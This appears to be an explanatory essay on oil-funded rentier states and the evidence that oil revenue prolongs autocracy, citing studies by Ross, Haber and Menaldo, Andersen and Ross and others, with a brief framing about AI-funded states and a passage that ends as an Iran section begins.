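# Oil-funded states and what they show about governments that do not need their citizens' labor

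## Why a government's source of income might shape how it rules

Oil-funded states are countries whose governments get most of their income from oil and gas and collect comparatively little tax from their own people. The best-known examples are around the Persian Gulf, but Libya, Algeria, Nigeria, Angola and Venezuela have also been funded this way for long periods. The industry that funds these governments employs very few people. Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, estimated that oil provided more than 90 percent of budget revenue in the Arab oil states, while no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force produced and distributed the oil wealth.

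Political scientists took an interest in oil-funded states because they seem to be exceptions to the tendency of governments to become more democratic as incomes rise. The rich oil monarchies have stayed autocratic. One explanation is that a government has little reason to answer to its citizens if it does not need their money or work. If that is right, the oil states may also help us predict how an AI-funded state would govern. No such state exists yet, but its revenue would come mainly from AI systems, through taxes on their owners, royalties or public ownership. How useful the comparison is depends first on why oil income would affect politics. Scholars have offered several reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

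### Rent and the rentier state

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning a scarce resource, beyond what it costs to produce and sell it. A barrel of oil that costs 10 dollars to pump and ship and sells for 70 yields a rent of 60. Adam Smith observed that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. An oil exporter's revenue can therefore triple because of events abroad, without anyone at home working harder.

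In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. His essay was mostly about economic development, and only at the end, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he remarked that such governments could expand without taxing their citizens. This made the governments independent of their citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation".

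Beblawi narrowed the definition of a rentier state with four conditions. First, rents must predominate in the economy, which he conceded is a matter of judgment. Second, they must come from abroad, because rents paid at home depend on a productive domestic economy, while foreign buyers can support a country that produces little else. Third, only a few people generate the rent, and the majority distribute or use it, so a country that lives on tourism does not qualify if most of its people work to earn the money. Fourth, the government must be the main recipient. Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 volume *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, distinguished production states, which draw their revenue from the domestic economy, from allocation states, whose main task is to distribute revenue from abroad.

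This definition doesn't mention oil, and it seems to fit copper and diamond exporters too, but not exporters of coffee or cotton, whose harvests need many workers and whose earnings go mostly to private growers and traders. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, proposes extending the idea of rent to foreign aid, workers' remittances and the privileges that governments create by manipulating the economy. He also thinks that scholars of the Middle East have overstated the role of oil. Aid resembles oil income because it usually reaches the government first, but remittances go to private individuals, so a government that wants a share still has to collect taxes.

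The political resource curse is the claim that resource income, above all from oil, makes authoritarian rule last longer or democracy less likely. Smith and Waldner distinguish three views among scholars: that oil makes countries less democratic, that it prolongs autocracies that arose for other reasons, and that it stabilizes governments in general. The early case studies of the Middle East supported at most the second and third views, because every country they covered had long been autocratic. Venezuela fits only the third view. Terry Lynn Karl argued in the 1980s and 1990s that oil wealth had helped end military rule there and then helped keep a democracy stable for decades.

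Regime durability, the outcome to be explained, is how long one ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders stay in place. A regime can be replaced by a democracy or by another autocracy, so an oil state can lose its rulers without its people gaining any power.

### What citizens can withhold

The oldest part of the argument concerns taxes. A ruler who wants to tax has to find income, value it and collect a share, and the people who hold it can hide it, move it or refuse to pay. Force works up to a point, but collectors and soldiers cost money, and frightened merchants trade less. Rulers have therefore often conceded rights or services to get people to pay, an exchange known as tax bargaining. Historians trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to sovereigns' attempts to raise taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) identifies this history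 as the basis for the claim that a government that can sell oil taxes its people lightly, and that they therefore press less hard for a say in how it rules.

Citizens can withhold labor and military service as well as taxes. A government whose revenue depends on factories has a reason to keep workers educated and healthy, and a strike can hurt it. A government that relies on a mass army has to consider whether conscripts will fight and whether they will obey orders to fire on a crowd. Oil removes almost all of a government's need for taxpayers and for most citizens' labor. The government still needs soldiers, but it can pay them with oil money and, if it is rich enough, hire them from abroad.

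It is less certain than the slogan implies that tax bargaining took place outside Europe. Ross cites Laurie Brand's study of Jordan, which linked a fall in foreign aid and remittances during the 1980s to stronger pressure for political representation. He also cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes there had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not turned into campaigns for democracy. For a refusal to pay to become a bargain, somebody must be able to make an offer on the taxpayers' behalf and hold the ruler to it. Researchers have since examined this condition more closely in towns and field experiments.

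### From oil income to lasting autocracy

Ross drew five mechanisms from the scattered case studies and tried to test each one. His data covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and democracy by the Polity score, a widely used yearly rating of a country's institutions, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. He compared each country's score with its oil exports five years earlier, holding constant income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the group of rich industrial countries and the earlier score. On his estimates, a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. Other scholars have disputed whether this figure shows a causal effect.

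The first mechanism is low taxation. The second is patronage. The government spends its income on jobs, contracts and benefits, so people who might have opposed it have something to lose. Beblawi describes a system in the Gulf in which nearly every citizen could expect a government post. The law also required foreigners who wanted to practice a trade to find a local sponsor, the *kafil*, who lent his name in return for a share of the proceeds, so citizenship itself became a source of rent.

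Third, a rich government can keep independent groups from forming. Historians have credited self-supporting merchants and manufacturers with much of the push for democracy in England and France. No such class appears where business depends on state contracts. Scholars disagree about how deliberate this was. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry held that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and replaced them with compliant ones. Ruth First, who studied Libya, saw no consistent policy against private business, but it had little room to grow beside the state's own ventures.

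The fourth and simplest mechanism is repression. People in oil states may want democracy as much as anyone, but their government can afford more police and soldiers. During an oil boom in the 1990s, for example, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its armed forces and trained a special presidential guard.

The fifth mechanism works through society rather than the government's budget, and it bears most directly on labor. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that industrial growth moves people into specialized jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and gain skills that give them bargaining power against elites. He remarked that if wealth alone produced democracy, Kuwait and Libya would be models of it. Oil can make a country rich without moving many people into specialized jobs.

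To test these ideas, Ross added a measure of each mechanism to his regression. If oil hinders democracy by keeping taxes low, the estimated effect of oil should shrink once the regression includes taxes, because taxes would account for part of it.

| Mechanism | Measure that Ross added | Change in the estimated effect of oil |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains | 17 percent smaller |
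| Patronage spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7 percent smaller |
| Blocked groups | Government activity as a share of GDP | No change |
| Repression | Military budget as a share of national product | 6 percent smaller |
| Repression | Military personnel as a share of the labor force | 7 percent larger |

Taxation explains the oil effect best, but in every row most of the effect remains after the measure is added. The tax result fades when the tax measure is lagged by two or three years. Ross inferred from this that people respond to a tax increase at once or not at all, which is hard to reconcile with the English and French account, in which bargaining built institutions over generations. The measure for blocked groups is only a proxy, because Ross had no good data on civic associations.

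Oil exporters spent more on their militaries, which would fit the idea that oil money funds repression, but they did not have more soldiers. Ross considered whether governments spent more to respond to ethnic conflict caused by oil, rather than to repress their citizens, but a measure of ethnic tension did not explain the higher spending.

Ross found that countries with more men in industry and services, and more women in industry, were more democratic, while secondary schooling, college enrollment and urbanization made no detectable difference. But the data covered only about 75 countries, and he called the evidence that oil holds back occupational change "somewhat weak". The link that matters most for a government that does not need its citizens' labor is therefore among the least tested. Ross described the results on mechanisms as a whole as suggestive, not conclusive.

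In four of these mechanisms oil changes what a ruler can afford, and in the fifth it changes society. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, adds a group of theories in which oil changes what the ruler wants. The more rent comes with office, the more an incumbent stands to lose by leaving, and the more he will spend to stay. Low taxes and a large police budget could then both result from his fear of losing office.

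### How far oil is a natural experiment

Ordinary comparisons cannot easily show whether a government's income shapes its conduct, because its conduct also shapes its income. A predatory government, for example, may have few taxpayers because it has ruined them. The ideal test would give revenue to some governments at random. Oil looks like the closest available substitute. It resembles a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control assign the treatment in a way that allows comparison. Oil deposits formed long before governments existed, and world prices rise and fall for reasons that no small exporter controls.

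In a study that Ross describes, Pedro Vicente used luck in finding oil to compare two African island countries. Prospectors found oil in the waters of São Tomé and Príncipe but not around Cape Verde. In household surveys, perceived corruption rose considerably in São Tomé relative to Cape Verde across many public services.

Most comparisons are less tidy because a country's oil revenue depends partly on its politics. A deposit brings in no revenue until a company has found it and paid for the wells, and companies care whether a government will keep its word. Known reserves therefore depend on politics as well as geology. Revenue also depends on the contract. Until the nationalizations of the 1970s, foreign firms kept much of the rent from oil in developing countries, so two governments with equal production could have very unequal revenues. Comparisons based on price swings partly share this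 problem, because a jump in the price enriches only countries where someone has already drilled.

Oil's share of GDP also depends on politics. A badly governed economy produces less of everything else, so oil makes up a larger share of its GDP even if it extracts no more oil. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, point out that lasting features of a country's institutions partly determine both the numerator and the denominator of such ratios, as well as the type of regime. A correlation between these ratios and regime type may therefore reflect only their shared causes. Smith and Waldner reviewed the field much later and still found very few studies whose design overcame this problem.

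### Income per head or share of revenue

Ross's 2001 measure, which was based on oil exports, makes poor countries look oil-rich, as he explained in his 2013 review. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria, but Nigeria exported more because Americans were rich enough to burn their own. This is a problem because poor countries have more political trouble for many reasons besides oil.

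Two other measures have largely replaced it in the debate. Oil income per head is the value of a country's oil and gas production divided by its population. Fiscal reliance is the share of government revenue that comes from natural resources. Countries with the same oil income per head can differ widely in fiscal reliance. If two governments each collect 5,000 dollars per inhabitant from oil, and one also collects 15,000 in taxes while the other collects 500, fiscal reliance is 25 percent in the first country and 91 percent in the second.

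Fiscal reliance comes closer to measuring whether a government needs its taxpayers, which is what Mahdavy and Beblawi had in mind. Haber and Menaldo also chose this measure. Treasury reports let them follow it over very long periods, back to 1821 in Mexico, and see countries before and after oil. Nigeria's government, for instance, drew about 1 percent of its revenue from oil at independence in 1960, and the share did not pass 20 percent until 1970.

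A government partly chooses its fiscal reliance on oil, which makes this measure weaker. A government that cannot or will not tax will rely heavily on any oil it owns, and the same incapacity may explain why it is an autocracy. Oil income per head is less exposed to this problem because it does not depend on tax policy or the size of the rest of the economy, but it counts money that the government may never receive. Actual oil revenue would be a better measure, but it is hard to measure. Governments receive it as royalties, taxes, fees, signing bonuses and state company profits, often through several agencies, and some hide part of it by understating the value of the fuel they sell at home.

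### A ruler's budget

A small model, which is this reference's own illustration with invented numbers, shows what oil does and does not change in a ruler's calculation. The ruler keeps

R + tY(g) − g

where R is oil income, t the tax rate, g what he spends on his citizens, and Y(g) what they produce when he spends that much. The spending in question makes people more productive: roads, schools, courts. Let output be Y = 100√g, so that each additional unit of spending helps less than the one before, and let the tax rate be 0.2.

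Without oil, an extra unit of spending raises output by 50/√g and the ruler's tax take by a fifth of that, 10/√g. He spends until the extra tax just covers the extra cost, at g = 100. His citizens then produce 1,000, and he collects 200 in tax and keeps 100 after paying for the spending.

If the ruler also has oil worth 500, his best level of spending is still 100. He receives the oil income whatever he spends, so it doesn't affect whether one more unit of spending brings in more than one unit of tax. A purely selfish ruler with an oil field therefore has the same reason as before to build the road.

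A ruler with oil loses a smaller share of his money when citizens refuse to pay taxes. If they refuse and he stops spending on them, a ruler without oil loses all he has, while a ruler with oil loses 100 out of 600. If they refuse after he has already spent the money, the first ruler is 100 in debt and the second still has 400. The threat of refusal that won concessions from the first ruler therefore puts little pressure on the second.

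| | No oil, tax 0.2 | Oil of 500, tax 0.2 | Oil of 500, tax 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best spending on citizens | 100 | 100 | 6.25 |
| Citizens' output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Tax collected | 200 | 200 | 12.5 |
| What the ruler keeps | 100 | 600 | 506.25 |
| Share he loses in a tax refusal | 100% | 17% | 1% |
| Fiscal reliance on oil | 0% | 71% | 98% |

The last column shows a ruler who also cuts the tax rate to 0.05. He receives only a twentieth of what his spending adds to output, so the best level of spending for him drops from 100 to 6.25. Citizens pay less tax but end up much poorer, with 237.5 left after tax, down from 800. So oil first weakens citizens' bargaining power, and it lowers the ruler's return on investing in them only if he also cuts their taxes.

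Under the formula, the ruler has no reason to make the cut, because he would lose 93.75. But that is only about a sixth of his income, and he might well accept the loss to be rid of parliaments and tax revolts. A ruler without oil would lose nearly all his income from the same cut. The cut also raises fiscal reliance from 71 to 98 percent with no change in oil income, which illustrates the problem with that measure.

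The model wrongly predicts that Gulf governments that tax almost nobody will spend very little on their citizens. Beblawi lists free or nearly free education, health care and infrastructure, which he calls usually adequate and sometimes excellent. The model misses this because it leaves out a ruler's fear of losing office. Oil raises the value of that office from 100 to 600, so a real ruler has reason to buy loyalty even from people who pay no tax. The same reasoning would lead him to spend more on police. The model also assumes that citizens are as productive after the oil arrives as they were before, which may not hold if the new income comes from AI.

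## The nationalizations of the 1970s and the survival of autocracies

Around 1970, most oil-producing governments outside the West received only part of the rent from their own oil, but by the end of the decade they received nearly all of it. The change reached almost every exporter in the developing world within a few years, so researchers can compare the same countries before and after it. If oil income helps autocrats stay in power, it should have helped them much more after they gained control of it.

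### How governments took the rents

Seven Western companies dominated the oil trade until the 1970s. They owned the local firms that pumped the oil, and they also controlled shipping and marketing, so they could choose where their profits appeared. A company could, for example, sell crude from its subsidiary in Iraq to its own refinery in Europe at a low price, leaving little profit for Iraq to tax. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) explains that the companies kept most of the rents through this practice, called transfer pricing, and through contracts written in their favor.

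A government that tried to take more ran serious risks. Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, and two years later the United States and Britain played a key role in overthrowing the prime minister responsible, Mohammad Mosaddeq. The nationalization was reversed after his overthrow, and Painter and Brew (2023) write in *The Oil Issue in Iran* that the reversal confirmed the dominance of Western companies.

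Producer governments gained bargaining power during the 1960s, as demand for oil grew faster than new discoveries. The main exporters in the developing world had founded the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960 and began to act together. Prices then jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79. Governments renegotiated their contracts with the oil companies, and most later seized the companies' assets, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976. Qatar, Ecuador and the United Arab Emirates set up new state companies to run the seized assets, while Iraq used existing state companies that had been nearly idle. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate by Bernard Mommer that governments took half of the profits from oil in the early 1960s and, because of expropriation, 98 percent by 1974. State companies now control about 90 percent of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to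 TNSR's *Mahdavi Book Review Roundtable* (2021), a discussion of a book on these nationalizations.

Raising a government's share of oil profits from 50 to 98 percent roughly doubles what it earns from a given profit. If the profit on a barrel also rises from 1 dollar to 8, the government's income per barrel goes from 50 cents to 7.84 dollars, and most of the increase comes from the higher price. Governments that had collected taxes and royalties from foreign firms now sold the oil themselves through national companies. Rulers could use these companies to hand out jobs and contracts, and to keep the transactions secret.

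The timing of nationalizations was not random, which complicates comparisons of regimes before and after them. Paasha Mahdavi argues that weak leaders are more likely to nationalize. On a Harvard history site, he describes evidence from British Petroleum's archives and the letters of the shah of Iran that leaders considered their own political survival when deciding to nationalize. His statistical results in *Power Grab* (2020) indicate that nationalization increased the state's take of resource revenue and made both leaders and regimes more likely to survive.

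If weak leaders nationalize most often, they should also fall sooner, so this bias works against Mahdavi's result and makes it more convincing. Oil prices could bias the result in the other direction. In earlier work, Mahdavi (2014) argued that leaders nationalize to maximize revenue while minimizing foreign retaliation and trouble at home. They have the most to gain when prices are high, and high prices would have helped them stay in office even without nationalizing.

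### Comparing countries with their own past

Haber and Menaldo published the full results of their long-run study in 2011. They used data on 168 countries from 1800 to 2006 and mainly compared each country with itself at different times, because comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, for example, mixes the effect of oil with those of religion, colonial history and much else. Comparing Venezuela in 1910 with Venezuela in 1980 removes the effect of whatever stayed the same in between.

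Haber and Menaldo started with graphs of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight of these, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher, as the political resource curse predicts. In 19 the two rose together, and in the remaining 26 they saw no clear pattern. They then tested the 18 countries for which they had long records of how much the government relied on resource revenue, and found no stable long-run relationship between that reliance and the Polity score.

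Their main regression covered 163 countries. Leaving out several terms, it is

change in Polity = −0.087 × last year's Polity + 0.055 × last year's oil income

Polity runs from 0 to 100 here, and oil income is in thousands of dollars per person. The omitted terms include a constant for each country, which controls for its lasting characteristics, and one for each year, which controls for worldwide trends. They also include income, civil war and the spread of democracy in the region and the world.

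The coefficient on the previous year's Polity score means that about 9 percent of any departure from a country's usual score disappears each year. A lasting increase of 1,000 dollars in oil income per head would therefore raise the score by 0.055/0.087, or about 0.6 points, in the long run. This tiny positive effect is the "resource blessing" that Haber and Menaldo reported in some of their tests, whereas a resource curse would be a negative effect.

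### The break around 1980

Andersen and Ross reran this regression on the same data and got identical figures, but they objected to the conclusions. They pointed out that the graphs of individual countries have no control group. Suppose an oil state's Polity score rises from 20 to 30 over 20 years while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. A graph of the oil state alone would suggest that oil had helped, when it may have held the country back a great deal. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when the average score of the oil states rose but that of the other countries rose further and faster.

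This objection invalidates the graphs, which take up a large part of Haber and Menaldo's article, but not the main regression, which includes countries without oil. Andersen and Ross criticized Haber and Menaldo for assuming in that regression that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. No country produced any oil before 1860. In 1918 Mexico became the first to produce 100 dollars' worth per head, and as late as 1949 only four countries did. Even then, foreign companies kept most of the rent. A long dataset therefore includes many years in which the theory predicts no effect from oil.

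The simplest evidence for a break is how often countries became democracies. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data to calculate the yearly chance of a transition in countries above and below each of two levels of oil income per head.

| Yearly chance of becoming a democracy | Below $100 | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
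| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no difference to how often countries democratized. Afterwards, countries without much oil democratized at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at almost five times the rate of producers above 500 dollars. Their yearly chance of democratizing was 3.51 percent, or about 51 percent over 20 years, compared with 0.74 percent a year and about 14 percent over 20 years for producers above 500 dollars. At the lower threshold, the gap opened because countries without much oil began democratizing faster, while the producers' rate barely changed.

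Andersen and Ross then let the coefficient on oil in the regression differ before and after 1980. It was 0.048 before and −0.099 after. The difference is statistically significant, but the later coefficient on its own is not clearly different from zero. It is significantly negative for every break they tried from 1982 to 1990, and the effect is largest, at −0.292, with a break in 1984. That figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the largest of several estimates tends to be too large.

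The average effect of oil income is small. In Andersen and Ross's preferred version, which looks at changes over five years, a rise of one standard deviation in oil income (2,618 dollars per head) lowers the Polity score by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. They put the long-run effects even lower, at 0.6 and 2.9 points, but these look like what would remain of a temporary rise after five more years. In their model, about 60 percent of a country's score carries over from one five-year period to the next. If the oil income lasted, its effect would build up each period, and by the usual formula the loss of 1 point would grow to about 2.5. Oil still explains little of how countries change over time. Andersen and Ross calculate that it accounts for about 4.5 percent of the variation in the scores of authoritarian oil producers after 1984.

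They think even these estimates are too low, because the model averages the effect across autocracies and democracies, while other research finds that oil keeps autocracies from democratizing and has no average effect on democracies. About two-thirds of oil-rich countries are authoritarian. If the whole effect falls on them, it is about 1.5 times the average, which is larger but still small.

A small average effect can also result from a large difference in the chance of a rare event. A country that becomes a democracy may gain 50 points on the Polity scale at once, while most autocracies gain nothing in a typical five years. The table shows a gap of about 2 percentage points a year between countries with and without oil, or about 10 over five years. Ten percent of a 50-point gain is 5 points. We should therefore expect an average loss of only a few points even if oil halved the chance of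 democratization.

It is harder to show that the nationalizations caused the break. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove it, because they lack reliable data on when each government gained control, which took five or ten years in many countries. The larger government share is also not enough by itself to explain the break. The regression measures the value of oil production, so it already counts higher prices as more oil income. If half of the rent had no effect on democracy before 1970, it is not obvious why all of it should have had a strong effect after 1980.

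Andersen and Ross argue that the revenue of autocratic producers passed some threshold in the mid to late 1970s, which let them withstand the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s. This seems plausible, and it implies that oil's effect depends on how much pressure rulers face. Fewer autocracies of any kind were democratizing before 1980, so there were fewer transitions for oil money to prevent.

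In some versions of the regression, oil has a positive estimated effect on democracy before 1980. Andersen and Ross suspect that the causation runs the other way, because rich democracies invest more in finding and extracting their oil, but they call the result an unresolved puzzle.

### Rival autocrats

Most of this research is about whether autocracies become democracies, but autocracies give way to new autocracies about as often. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) covers both outcomes in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, 2.2 percent of the autocracies gave way to a democracy and 2.4 percent to a new autocracy. Iraq went from one autocracy to another four times between 1958 and 1979.

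Wright, Frantz and Geddes split each country's oil income into its average over the whole period and how far each year was above or below that average. The averages show whether oil-rich countries differ from oil-poor ones, and the yearly differences show what happens when the same country gets more oil income than usual. The table gives the main coefficients from the study's online appendix. A negative coefficient means the event is less likely.

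| Event | Higher average oil income | Oil income above the country's average |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy becomes a democracy | −0.169 | −0.038 |
| A rival group sets up a new autocracy | −0.023 | −0.347 |

Countries with a lot of oil democratize less often than countries with little. When a country's oil income rises, its rulers become less likely to lose power to rival autocrats, but their chance of losing power to a democracy does not detectably change. A rise of one standard deviation cuts the odds of a takeover by rivals by about a third, from 2.4 percent a year to about 1.6 percent. Only two of the estimates, −0.169 and −0.347, are statistically significant.

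The −0.038 estimate has a large standard error, so it does not prove that rising oil income has no effect on democratization. For the same rise in oil income, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 percent lower odds of democratization to 46 percent higher odds. That range includes an effect as large as the one on takeovers by rivals. The evidence that oil income protects against rivals is stronger, but the evidence that the two effects differ is fairly weak.

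Yearly departures may also be a poor way to detect an effect on democracy. Andersen and Ross note that most oil-rich governments have savings or stabilization funds and borrow heavily when prices fall, so their spending changes less than their income. Andersen and Ross also expect political institutions to change slowly. When they moved from one-year to five-year effects in Haber and Menaldo's model, the estimated effect of oil grew almost fivefold. But if the effect depends mainly on the level of oil over decades, researchers have to rely more on comparisons between countries, which Haber and Menaldo distrusted.

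Wright and colleagues found that dictatorships spend more on their militaries when oil income rises, and they suggest that this protects them against rivals by deterring coups. Ross had also found higher military spending among oil exporters, but not larger armies, so the money may go into better pay and equipment for existing soldiers. This spending could satisfy officers who might otherwise seize power, and it need not mean that the government represses its citizens more.

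The effect on rivals does not seem to have started with the nationalizations. Wright and colleagues estimated it at −0.32 before 1980 and −0.47 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half of the rent may already have been enough to keep an officer corps content. The link between average oil income and democratization is about twice as strong after 1980 as before, which agrees with Andersen and Ross, but this difference could also be due to chance.

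### Autocracies that never changed

Methods that compare a country only with itself work poorly when the outcome is simply democracy or autocracy, because a country that never switches provides no information and the usual version of such a model drops it. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark found that this would remove half of their 166 countries, including 58 that had always been autocracies and 25 that had always been democracies. The lasting autocracies are the cases in which oil might have prevented a transition, so dropping them makes oil look better for democracy than it is.

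They therefore kept all the countries and used a model that treats unobserved differences between countries as random. Using data from 1901 to 2006, they estimated how a country's chance of being a democracy depends on the previous year's resource income as a share of GDP, and let the effect differ between autocracies and democracies. The coefficient is −5.13 for autocracies and −5.13 + 4.88 = −0.25, close to zero, for democracies. More reliance on resources makes an autocracy less likely to democratize and does not noticeably endanger a democracy.

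Wiens and colleagues use Egypt and Saudi Arabia to show the size of the effect. If resource income rises by 10 percent, the chance of becoming a democracy the next year falls by about 3 percent in a country like Egypt and 12 percent in one like Saudi Arabia. The effects differ mostly because the increase is relative to each country's starting level, which they set at 5 percent of GDP in the Egyptian case and 25 percent in the Saudi one. A 10 percent increase is therefore half a percentage point of GDP in the first and 2.5 points in the second. If the increase is permanent, the effects accumulate, and after ten years the chance is about 14 percent lower in the Egyptian case and 55 percent lower in the Saudi one. These are relative reductions in an already small chance, which they assume to be 5 percent for the illustration.

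Keeping all the countries requires a strong assumption. The model gives unbiased results only if unobserved differences between countries are unrelated to how much they rely on resources, and Haber and Menaldo's whole objection was that they are related. Wiens and colleagues ran a standard test comparing this model with one that drops half the countries, and found no systematic difference. The test offers limited reassurance because the comparison model leaves out so many countries. They also measure resource reliance as a share of GDP, which politics itself affects. They chose this measure because they think a ruler bargains with citizens only if he depends on their money, and because it tracks fiscal reliance fairly closely where both measures are available (the correlation is 0.72 for oil).

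Other work supports the distinction between autocracies and democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries that made large discoveries with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no oil shock. In most cases democracy was lower in the long run than in the synthetic control, but countries that were already very democratic did not suffer. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent large oil finds have not fundamentally changed its politics in the ways the curse predicts. It is early to judge, since lasting effects on institutions could take decades to appear.

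The results for democracies provide little evidence about democracies that get most of their income from oil, because hardly any have existed. Every country that Wiens and colleagues classed as highly dependent on resources was an autocracy. They put Norway, the usual example of an oil-rich democracy, in the low-dependence group because it has so much other income. Their estimate for a highly dependent democracy is therefore an extrapolation from countries with lower dependence.

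### How much depends on the Arabian Peninsula

Many of the world's largest oil producers per head are neighboring Arab monarchies. Eleven countries produced more than $500 of oil per head in 1970. Eight were Arab states, and the other three were Gabon, Trinidad and Venezuela. If something other than oil kept the Arab states autocratic, researchers comparing countries worldwide could easily mistake its effect for an effect of oil.

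Smith and Waldner argue that the political resource curse, so far as it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that scholars have mistaken the results of historical accidents in the Middle East and North Africa for a general law. They observe that since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. In Africa, most producers moved some way toward democracy and then stalled or slipped back. In Southeast Asia, some producers, such as Indonesia, democratized, while others remained dictatorships. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to each autocracy's institutions and the groups that supported it, which were partly in place before the oil money.

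Smith and Waldner also see survivorship bias in the data on the small Gulf monarchies, which include only the states that lasted. A tiny sheikhdom with oil had a good chance of becoming a sovereign state, because it had money and foreign powers had reason to protect it. One without oil was more likely to end up inside a larger country, so the data are missing the small states without oil that we would want for comparison. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find evidence of a curse. They even suggest that oil has helped new democracies consolidate in some parts of the world since the 1970s.

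Andersen and Ross used a measure devised by Haber and Menaldo, which is each oil producer's Polity score minus the average score of countries in the same region that do not rely on resources. If the pattern were only regional, this measure should remove it, but oil still had a more negative effect after 1980 than before in all four of their tests, and significantly so in three.

Wright and colleagues repeated their estimates without the Middle East and North Africa. The link between average oil income and less frequent democratization shrank only from −0.169 to −0.141 and remained significant. The protective effect of rising oil income against rivals shrank from −0.347 to −0.294 and was significant only at the 10 percent level. This loss of precision is unsurprising because oil income varies much more over time in the average Middle Eastern country than elsewhere, so excluding the region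 removes much of the information.

These checks suggest that Smith and Waldner go too far when they confine the curse to one peninsula. But neither check corrects for survivorship bias, and both are consistent with considerable regional differences. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, finds what its abstract calls a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy worldwide, with notable variation between regions and institutional settings. A meta-analysis can average out chance differences between studies, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and uses newer ratings of democracy, also finds signs of a curse at first, but they depend on which other factors the researchers control for.

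The evidence supports a narrower claim than "oil hinders democracy". Since about 1980, autocracies with a large oil income have become democracies less often than other autocracies, both inside and outside the Middle East. It is reasonable to think that oil is part of the reason, but the evidence relies heavily on comparisons between countries, so the size of its contribution is uncertain. The evidence that oil protects autocrats from their rivals comes from better comparisons, although the estimates are less precise when the Middle East is excluded. There is little evidence that oil topples democracies that were well established before it arrived.

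### What happens when the oil runs down

If oil income helps autocracies last, losing it should make them more likely to change. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tests this on 36 countries whose oil and gas production per head peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. It measures democracy with a Varieties of Democracy index that rates elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association from 0 to 1. The study follows each country from ten years before its peak to 20 years after, and adjusts for lasting differences between countries and the general trend in the sample.

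Democracy in these countries moved in line with the general trend before the peak and began to rise afterwards. After ten years, 33 of the 36 countries had gained, and after 15 years the average gain was about 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 15. Countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points. Those that peaked earlier gained about 8, which could be chance. In the later group, the six countries with the most oil per head gained about 20 points and the others 14, but with so few countries this difference could also be chance.

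Government revenue also fell after the peak. In the 27 countries with data, it was lower by about 10 percent of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. We would expect this sequence if oil money had been keeping opposition down. The evidence is useful because the researchers did not need to compare an oil monarchy with a country that never had oil.

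Andersen, Hamang and Ross consider it unlikely that their result is explained by other events that changed politics around the time oil production peaked. War can cut production but rarely makes a government more accountable, and the peaceful reforms that can do so usually attract investment and raise production. Their main result also held when they excluded 13 countries where the peak came close to a coup, a war, an oil shock or another major event.

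Some of the cases still fit the explanation badly. Albania, Hungary and Romania stayed in the sample when the researchers removed 13 others, yet they democratized when communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe. Hungary had one of the largest gains, as did the United States, whose federal government has never depended on oil revenue. The study also dates the change from the peak in production, which can come well before the peak in revenue. Saudi Arabia's production per head peaked in 1974, just after prices had jumped, and the government then had far more money than before. The early peaks are therefore a poor test of what happens when a government loses its oil income, and the later group of 22 countries deserves more weight.

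Even the later group did not become as democratic as countries without oil after its production fell. The gap in democracy had widened during the ten years before these producers reached peak production. After the peak, it stopped widening but remained large.

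## Iran's oil-funded monarchy and its fall in 1979

Oil income seems to help autocracies last, but it did not save Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah of Iran. His monarchy fell in February 1979, about five years after the steepest rise in oil income in the country's history. Mahdavy had Iran in mind when he described the rentier state. The shah needed little from taxpayers and had a large, well-equipped army, yet he lost power to a movement of clerics, shopkeepers, students and workers. The movement included a few tens of thousands of oil workers, whose strike cut off most of his income.

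### How oil freed the shah from his allies

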